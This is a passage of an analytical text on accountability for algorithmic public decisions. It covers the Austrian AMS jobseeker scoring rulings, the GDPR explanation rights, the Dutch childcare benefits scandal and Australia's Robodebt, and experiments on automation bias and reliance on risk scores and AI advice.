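In SCHUFA, a credit agency calculated the score and a separate bank used it, whereas the AMS would have done both. The AMS could therefore have explained the score itself, which would have narrowed the gap that worried the European court. The Austrian judges nevertheless applied the same principle, because separating the score from the approval might be a mere formality inside one organisation too. They left open whether a place in group B or C would affect a jobseeker seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. Jobseekers have no legal right to a particular course, but losing one can still make it harder to find a job.

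On 1 September 2025 the federal administrative court again ruled in favour of the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the main reason was that counsellors kept full power to decide and could use additional information to override the score. After the 2023 ruling, the power to decide should not have been enough on its own. Counsellors' ability to use additional information is a better argument, since it bears on how much the score counted. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

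The AMS won the case, but by then it had had to delete all the data and the project had ended for good, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound described the ruling as support for continued use of AMAS, although there was no longer a system to use. The ban still served as a form of accountability, because it made the AMS justify the software before any jobseeker depended on it.

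### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided another case from Austria, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached this rating. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

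The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A copy of the formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what she can see.

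For a jobseeker in group C, a useful explanation of her score might be that three more months of work in the past four years would have put her in group B. She could check this against her own records and correct a mistake, which would be harder with a list of coefficients.

The ruling protects jobseekers less when decisions are mixed, because the right to this information applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. If a court finds that counsellors made the decisions themselves, the AMS no longer has to explain the score under this provision, even if the score influenced those decisions. The AMS had planned to tell jobseekers about the most important factors anyway, but it could drop that voluntary commitment.

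### Two counsellors with the same record

Suppose AMAS had gone ahead and two counsellors each handled 400 jobseekers in a year. Each accepted the proposed group in 380 cases, an agreement rate of 95%. Ms Huber read every file, asked about debts and health, and considered whether the score fitted. Mr Berger accepted the score unless the jobseeker complained, and 20 did.

A court that looked only at how often the result followed the score, as the facts in SCHUFA might suggest, would treat both counsellors as rubber stamps, and one that looked only at their formal power to override the score would accept both as real decision-makers. The questions that the supreme administrative court sent back are better for telling the two apart, because they cover what else each counsellor considered and how much it mattered.

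The AMS could start with their notes on the 20 overrides. Ms Huber's might mention facts that the software did not have, such as a completed course of addiction treatment, while Mr Berger's would mostly record complaints. But the other 380 cases matter more, and there is little record of how a counsellor came to agree with the score. The AMS could log whether a counsellor opened the file before the score, although an experienced counsellor may need only a few minutes for a simple case. It could also ask counsellors for a first judgement before showing them the score, as the experiments on machine recommendations do to measure reliance.

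The AMS could test this directly by inserting 20 invented cases with an obvious mistake in the data, such as a birth date that makes a man of 25 appear to be 55. If Ms Huber questioned 16 of the scores and Mr Berger only two, their identical agreement rates would no longer matter much. The AMS would also have to show that it did not discourage either of them from disagreeing, as it would by asking for written reasons only when they rejected a score.

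Jobseekers could not collect this evidence themselves, because the employment service (AMS) controls the logs and the working conditions. The GDPR also requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to prove that it processes them lawfully. If the AMS had kept no evidence, it could hardly rely on any care its counsellors had taken.

Even with good evidence, the law could treat the same score as an unlawful automated decision when Mr Berger uses it and as ordinary advice when Ms Huber does. Jobseekers do not choose their counsellor, so their right to an explanation would depend on who was free that day. A court that has to approve or ban the whole system would need to find out which counsellor's use of the score is more typical.

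### Poland's experience with overrides

Poland had already introduced a similar system. From 2014, its employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Counsellors could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Allhutter and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues, which also found that counsellors became more suspicious of jobseekers who asked how the system had calculated the result.

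An override rate this low makes it unlikely that counsellors carefully reviewed most profiles. They may still have had some influence, because staff who enter a person's answers can affect the profile before the software calculates it, as Dutch officials did with their forms.

Poland's system ended because of a legal challenge rather than the overrides. The human rights ombudsman brought the case, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set the rules on what data the offices could collect. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The Austrian authority made a similar argument about the legal basis for AMAS and lost. Such arguments are easier to prove than rubber-stamping because a court only has to read the law. But they leave the government free to pass a better statute and start again with the same habits in the employment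 offices.

### The United Kingdom's wording

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

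This suits the two counsellors' case better than the old wording. Mr Berger's signature would probably not be meaningful, while Ms Huber's review would be. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they should weigh it up with other relevant factors rather than apply it routinely. The regulator also warns about automation bias but sets no minimum override rate. A fixed minimum could easily lead counsellors to reject a few sound scores each month to meet it.

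The consequences are milder than in the EU. British law now generally allows significant automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. AMAS used information about health impairments, so a British version could also have had to meet those conditions.

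The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score influenced the result, while the British wording depends on what the person contributed. A counsellor who studies a file for an hour and then follows the score because it is usually right has been meaningfully involved, but a court could still find that the score was decisive. Neither test determines whether she deserves blame if the score was wrong.

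### Why investments usually fall outside

All these rights belong to individuals. The mining company and the furniture maker in the earlier examples are not natural persons, so neither could use Article 22 to challenge a state fund's sale of its shares or demand an explanation of its risk score. Citizens could not use these rights merely because the sale reduced the value of a fund they own collectively. The same limits apply to a vote by SKAI on whether to buy a company, wherever the fund is based.

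There are limited exceptions. If a fund's software rates a named executive as a fraud risk and the fund relies on that rating when it refuses to deal with her, she may have rights over her own data. A scholar who applies for a fellowship is also in a stronger legal position than a museum that applies for a grant, even if the same software rejects both. Other laws, including the EU's AI Act, impose duties on those who build or use such systems, but whether those laws cover an investment decision depends on what the system is for.

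## The Netherlands and Australia: who answered after wrongful benefit debts

Austria's data protection authority stopped the jobseeker score before anybody depended on it. In the Netherlands and Australia, nobody stopped the software before the state demanded money back from people who had been entitled to all or most of it. Ministers, judges and investigators then had to decide who would answer for the debts. The Dutch agency had used software to choose which families its officials would check, while the Australian agency had used it to replace most of the checking.

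### A high score without a reason

The Dutch childcare benefit, a different payment from the child benefit described earlier, covers part of what working parents spend on a nursery or childminder. The benefits branch of the tax administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the amount after the year ends. Families get the money quickly, but a later downward correction leaves them with a debt.

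From 2013 the agency used a risk model to screen applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that the agency had judged correct or incorrect, gave each new one a risk score, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, because the agency did not need it to assess the risk of a mistake.

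According to Amnesty, the official who reviewed a file was not told why it had scored high. The cause might have been a change in working hours, a low income or a foreign passport. An official who knows that a file was flagged because an invoice doesn't match a claim can check the invoice and close the file. Without a reason, the official doesn't know which document would clear the family, and the easiest course is to keep asking for papers until one is missing. If officials had seen nationality among the reasons, they could also have objected to its use.

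The reviewers had the authority to reach a different result, but they lacked information that meaningful human involvement requires. Parents knew even less, because the agency often asked for evidence without explaining what was wrong. It stopped some families' payments while it waited. When a group of parents finally received their files in December 2019, officials had blacked out large parts of them.

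### From a small gap to the whole sum

The model affected who was reviewed. The size of the debt depended on the law and on how the agency and the courts interpreted it.

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €13,000 in a year, of which the benefit covers €12,000, and she can prove that she paid €12,700. The missing €300 is 2.3% of the cost. Under a proportional rule, she would lose the same share of her benefit and repay about €280. The agency instead held that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year, so she would have to repay €12,000, 43 times as much. The agency applied this rule for years, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it.

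The agency's collection policy added to the damage. If it attributed a debt to "intent or gross negligence", it refused the parent an ordinary payment plan. According to an opinion article, Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, many families then took out new loans, gave up jobs because they could no longer afford childcare, and sold their homes, often below market value.

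On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the statute and held that the agency could reclaim money in proportion, though Parliament had not changed the law. The agency had long argued that the statute left it no choice, and the court had previously accepted that argument.

### What the software caused

If two parents have the same €300 gap in their evidence and the model flags only one of them, partly because of her passport, she owes €12,000 and the other parent owes nothing because nobody looks at his file. The model caused that difference. But the flagged parent would also have owed €12,000 after a random check, so the difference between €280 and €12,000 comes from the strict rule. A proportional rule would have greatly reduced what the discrimination cost her, but it would not have made the discrimination any more lawful. Without the model, the strict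 rule would still have applied to every family that came to the agency's attention in some other way.

In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the Dutch tax administration stopped the benefits of parents who used it. These families came under scrutiny because of the suspicion against the agency, not because of individual risk scores. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the administration had treated 232 families in this case with disproportionate harshness. Parents qualify for compensation because of how the administration treated them, regardless of why it first examined their file, so the number of recognised victims does not show how many people the risk model harmed.

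### Resignations, fines and no trial

| Date | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation |
| October 2019 | Council of State | Ended the all-or-nothing rule |
| December 2019 | Menno Snel, state secretary for finance | Resigned |
| July 2020 | Data Protection Authority | Found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory |
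| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee | Reported "unprecedented injustice", with failings by government, parliament and judges |
| December 2020 | Government | Promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 |
| January 2021 | Public Prosecution Service | Declined to open a criminal investigation |
| January 2021 | Government of Mark Rutte | Resigned as a whole |
| December 2021 | Data Protection Authority | Fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality data |
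| April 2022 | Data Protection Authority | Fined it €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist |
| February 2024 | Parliamentary inquiry | Again found that all three branches of the state had failed |

The government resigned two months before an election and stayed on as caretaker. Rutte's party won, and he led the next government too. But Eric Wiebes, who had earlier been responsible for the tax administration, left office immediately, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

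The Ministry of Finance had filed the criminal complaint against its own tax administration in May 2020, over possible discrimination and demands for money that people did not owe. Prosecutors cannot charge the Dutch state, which has immunity, and they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. Both fines were payments from one part of the state to another.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and advised it to compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She later became the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

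### Dutch compensation in late 2026

Almost 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims. All of these parents had received a full assessment by February 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), though about 7,400 had objected to theirs. By the end of 2025 the government had paid out more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 each, according to its answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60% of the parents received the minimum of €30,000.

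A flat minimum spares parents from proving every loss to the organisation that wronged them. The article in Joop objects that such standard amounts do not distinguish between someone stuck for two years and someone who lived in uncertainty for sixteen. Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can apply for additional damages. In January 2025, a committee advised handling these claims through two routes with a common set of standard amounts, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but this involves a closer examination of what caused each loss and can produce a lower figure.

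By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for additional damages and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 others were waiting for an older committee that assesses actual losses one by one. At its existing pace, the committee would have needed 15 more years, so the government asked these parents to choose one of the two faster routes.

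The faster routes are also behind schedule. The foundation that runs one of them lets parents tell their story before it assesses the damage, and four out of five parents choose it over a quicker online service. In September 2026 it was completing about 300 cases a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone entitled an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Palmen set up a task force. In October the government also sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

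Courts have struggled to enforce the deadlines. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual damages had completely stalled and that the benefits agency was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale. It stopped imposing penalty payments for late decisions because they no longer sped up the agency. A lower court, Midden-Nederland, refused to follow. It argued that the law gives judges no power to omit the penalty, and that parents cannot enforce a ruling without one. It gave the agency 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, up to €15,000. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the judges acknowledged that departing from the highest court was unusual, but noted that the Council of State had itself stressed the value of dissent after the benefits affair.

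### Robodebt: one annual figure for 26 fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. To make the two comparable, the software divided the annual income evenly across fortnights, a method known as income averaging. The scheme used no machine learning or hidden risk factors.

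Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half of the tax year. She correctly reports no earnings in each of those 13 fortnights. The software divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every one, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Under a simplified rule, the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 therefore cuts her payment by A$540. Over 13 fortnights she would owe A$7,020, although she had received exactly what the law allowed.

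A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and claimed benefits for the same half-year without telling Centrelink about his earnings, would have the same annual income and the same debt, but his debt would be correct. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using the annual figure alone, but a payslip or a call to the employer would settle the matter. Averaging worked worst for people with irregular work, and particularly for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide, as an expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy.

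### How the recipient became the check

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) describes the older procedure, in which large discrepancies led compliance officers to review about 20,000 files a year manually. An officer contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply details of the payments. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

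Robodebt made the tax figure the primary source. Recipients received a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, and if they did not supply enough information, the department determined that they owed a debt. It could collect the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In the older procedure, a discrepancy had no effect until a person acted on it, like the flag in the invented fund. Under Robodebt, it led to a debt by default unless the person accused of owing the money stepped in before the deadline.

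The recipient was badly placed to do this. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so a letter in 2017 could require payslips from a café job six years earlier. Unlike her, the department had the legal power to demand these records from employers. If she had moved and never saw the letter, her silence counted against her just as a refusal to answer would.

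Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some lost far more, including Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

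Many people appealed, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it for everybody else. Appeals protected the people who made them but did not act as a check on the scheme, because the department could lose a case and cancel only that debt.

### The advice that dropped out

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful because the law required the actual income for each fortnight. In February 2015 officials put the proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a minute that mentioned the need for legislation. On 20 February he agreed that they should develop the proposal.

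By 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked for the relevant legal advice. The Department of Social Services left the most important document, the 2014 advice, out of its first response, so the Ombudsman was questioning the officials' account without it.

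### Settlements, hearings and findings

| Date | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Government | Stopped raising debts based only on averaging |
| November 2019 | Federal Court | Declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's consent |
| May 2020 | Government | Promised to refund about A$721 million |
| June 2021 | Federal Court | Approved a class-action settlement of A$112 million |
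| July 2023 | Royal Commission | Made findings against ministers and officials, and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission |
| July 2023 | Kathryn Campbell, former head of the Department of Human Services | Resigned from a later defence post after being suspended without pay |
| June 2024 | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Refused to investigate the six |
| September 2024 | Public Service Commission | Found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times |
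| March 2026 | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Found two of the six seriously corrupt and cleared four |
| June 2026 | Federal Court | Approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million |

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, changed what the other bodies could do. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Beach noted that many had never reached the claimants in the first class action, and that they supported a new and more serious claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires that an official knew or did not care that an act was unlawful, and knew or did not care that it would probably harm people. Two members of the original group sought to reopen the 2021 settlement, and the government settled again before the hearing.

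The Public Service Commission's inquiry named two former department heads, Campbell and Renée Leon, and found breaches by both. Officials who still worked for the government received reprimands, fines or demotions. Those who had left could not be given these penalties.

### Two corrupt officials and no prosecution

The anti-corruption commission at first saw no value in repeating the Royal Commission's work. It thought significant new evidence unlikely and pointed out that it could not impose sanctions, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The commission's head, Paul Brereton, knew Campbell from the army reserve and had delegated the decision to a deputy. The commission's inspector later found that he had still remained too closely involved. A new investigation began without him in April 2025.

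It covered five public servants and Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

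Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial on this evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that prosecutors cannot use what the two said in the commission's hearings. Their testimony to the Royal Commission was admissible but not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Withnell, for instance, admitted only to the anti-corruption commission that he had written the changes that made averaging seem to disappear from the proposal. A body that can force officials to explain themselves will learn more than a criminal court, but the protection that makes this fair can keep their answers out of a later trial.

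Morrison's case concerned what a minister may leave to others. The Royal Commission found that he knew the proposal relied on averaging and had read that it needed legislation. It found that he should have asked why this warning disappeared within two weeks, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. In remarks quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2026), Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the new investigation, did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing him.

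The two bodies partly answered different questions, since a minister can neglect his job without being dishonest. But they also disagreed about the same two weeks in 2015. The Royal Commission's reading seems stronger here, because Morrison had himself signed the minute containing the warning and could have resolved the contradiction by asking his department one question. Kilgour's team had evidence that the Royal Commission lacked, including Withnell's admissions, which showed more clearly how deliberately an official had disguised the plan. The team held its hearings in private, and Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised this at length.

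### What the Australian settlement pays

Up to A$475 million of the A$548.5 million is compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that financed part of the litigation. The rest covers legal fees and administration. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which put the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the government had expected to save.

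Under the settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can receive A$1,750 without proving harm, in addition to their earlier refunds. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

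People who received a letter, found their records and sent in the correct figures get nothing. They did the work that compliance officers used to do, so the department never used averaging to calculate a debt for them. Beach considered their exclusion fair because nobody had raised an unlawful debt against them.

The court heard in June that all individual claims should be paid by the end of July 2028. By October, Services Australia expected the first of these payments only in mid-2028, and the fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

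### Who paid and whose defence held

In both countries the state paid with taxpayers' money, including the victims' own. Beach explained that to prove misfeasance, the claimants would have had to show what individual officials knew or ignored, with an uncertain outcome, whereas making the government liable for what its officials did would have been "smooth sailing". A court could therefore compensate people without dividing the blame among those who designed, approved and ran the scheme, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

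Individuals lost office, reputation or salary, but none of the proceedings described here ended in a criminal conviction. The consequences fell mainly on ministers in the Netherlands and on public servants in Australia, partly because of timing. The Dutch committee reported while the responsible government was still in power and facing an election. Morrison's government had already lost office when the Royal Commission began in August 2022, so its ministers no longer had cabinet posts to resign from.

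Officials and ministers in both countries pointed to the law or to legal advice. Until 2019, Dutch courts accepted the agency's claim that it had to reclaim the whole sum, but then they rejected it. The Australian government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. Reliance on advice helped individuals more than it helped the state. It cleared Morrison of corruption and partly helped Withnell. Because the anti-corruption commission thought colleagues might have persuaded Withnell that no legislation was needed, it did not find that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. But it did not excuse him for misleading the officials who were supposed to give the advice.

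Appealing to policy was a weaker defence. Both governments could say that voters wanted them to be strict about fraud, and in the Netherlands parliament had pressed for it. The Dutch committee criticised parliament too, which meant ministers shared the responsibility. Australia's Royal Commission accepted that Morrison could set a policy of protecting the welfare budget, but held that he still had to make sure the scheme was lawful.

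Nobody avoided responsibility by blaming the software. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a tribunal member to check by hand, and the Dutch authority treated the model's use of nationality as the tax administration's own conduct. The defence would have been strongest for a Dutch official who received a high score, was never told the reason and asked a parent for one more document. It is unknown whether it would have succeeded, because none of the Dutch bodies judged these officials individually.

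## Experiments: what people do with a machine's recommendation

It would have been hard to judge each of the Dutch benefits officials fairly, because a case file usually records the final decision but not what the official would have decided without the software. In an experiment, researchers can show a recommendation to only some people, or ask people for their own answer before showing it.

### Following too much, too little or selectively

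*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, as the analyst did when confirming the false flag on the furniture maker. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who have seen a tool make mistakes may ignore it even if it is more accurate than they are.

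Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. For example, an official might accept every low score for applicants with foreign names but only half the low scores for everyone else. If both groups receive the same number of low scores, she accepts 75% of them overall. That looks like healthy scepticism, but she never applies it to applicants with foreign names. Even if the software treated both groups identically, her final decisions would still discriminate.

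### Advice from software and advice from people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people trust software more than other people. Participants typically made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

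Someone who first guesses 70 kilos, is advised that the answer is 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In six experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) found a different result for decisions about people. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, the algorithm's prediction had no more influence than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants,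 found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, but this time the researchers found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, or may have guessed what the experiment was about. The result is also weak evidence of how the same people would treat a file in their routine work, after handling many others.

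These experiments use a strict test of automation bias because they count only how much more software influences participants than a human adviser does. Participants who follow bad advice from both equally often show no bias on this test, although the bad advice still harms the teacher. This comparison suits an agency that is replacing a human expert with software. An agency that previously had no adviser would need to know how officials decide without any prediction.

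Studies of American courts point to selective adherence among professionals too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one.

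### A score that made people more cautious

Green and Chen's own experiment tested whether a risk score only improves people's estimates of risk or also changes how much weight they give to risk when they decide.

The experiment involved 2,140 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, whom a court can release or keep in jail. The others considered applications for government home improvement loans. In both settings, avoiding risk competes with another aim. Defendants have a claim to liberty, and the loans are meant to help people with low incomes, who are also more likely to default.

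Some participants in each setting saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, with no suggestion of what to decide. Three quarters of the participants made decisions on 30 cases each, and the rest only estimated the risk in 40 cases each. Green and Chen kept the two tasks apart because asking people to estimate the risk of default could make them think more about default when they made decisions. They used the average estimate for each case to infer how risky it had looked to the people deciding.

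In the loan setting, participants who saw the score estimated the risk of default more accurately, putting it at 24.3% on average, compared with 38.5% among those who did not see it. Participants rejected about the same share of applications with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%), a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though the score made applicants look much safer.

The score made participants more cautious at the same level of perceived risk. Participants without the score had an 8.7% chance of rejecting an applicant they judged to have a 30% risk of default, while those with it had an 18.8% chance. In Green and Chen's simulation, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk. With the added caution, it was 23.2%. On these figures, about 8 in every 100 applicants missed out on a loan because the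 score changed how participants weighed risk.

In the pretrial setting, participants with the score released more defendants who seemed safe and detained more who seemed dangerous. They detained fewer people overall, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In the simulation, the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap by 1.9 percentage points.

Participants did not notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, so asking them whether the score had made them more cautious would probably have produced the wrong answer. Nor were there any overrides to count, because the score did not propose a decision. In a real loan programme, the effect would amount to a stricter lending policy that no minister or board had chosen. It is less certain that the effect would occur there, because the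 participants were lay people earning about 15 dollars an hour and had no responsibility for real applicants.

### Child welfare workers who saw wrong scores

Experienced officials handling real cases did better in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports to send to an investigator. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later have to leave home or be reported again. If the score for the risk of leaving home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

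A technical fault made the software misread some of the records. In many of these cases it entered a zero where a family had a history with public services, so workers saw the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault, and researchers could later compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. The researchers could not ethically have created such errors on purpose in reports of child abuse.

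Workers did use the software. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because the number of investigators was limited, but they chose different reports. Among reports that should have triggered the approval rule, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also recognised many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

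Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports for which the software required a supervisor's approval to close. When a mistaken score had triggered that requirement, they still investigated 57%. Below the top of the scale, they treated overestimated and correct scores almost alike. A needless investigation burdens a family, but a worker who fears missing an abused child may consider it the lesser mistake.

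The correct score is only an estimate. Some of the differences arose because information about a family changed after the call, though the researchers considered this a minor factor. They also found no sign that the workers, unlike the Kentucky judges, followed high scores more readily for Black children than for white ones.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If caseworkers in most agencies do the same, an average measure of reliance will be misleading, because it combines many files in which the score hardly mattered with a few in which it mattered a great deal.

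### Language models as advisers

The scores in Allegheny County were single numbers. A language model can also generate reasons, and those reasons may sound convincing even when they are wrong.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which investors put together a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then change their allocation. On average they closed about 37% of the gap between their first choice and the recommendation. For example, an investor who began with 40% in shares and received a recommendation of 70% would move to about 51%. The model that produced the advice and the rationale given with it made little difference.

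The average shift of 37% towards the recommendation could mean that every investor moved about that far, or that 37% of them adopted it completely and the others ignored it. The experiment also does not show that the advice helped, because it had no group that revised its portfolios without advice. Investors who started with a poor balance of risk and return improved more than the rest, but people who start badly may improve on a second attempt anyway.

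For grants, the closest evidence comes from MIT Solve, an initiative of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social and health projects. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners assessed 48 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity challenge. One group worked without AI, another received AI recommendations to pass or fail each application, and a third received recommendations with written reasons. Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application than those without it. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners given reasons followed the recommendations 12 percentage points more often than those given recommendations alone. On factual criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. The pattern was similar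 for experts and volunteers.

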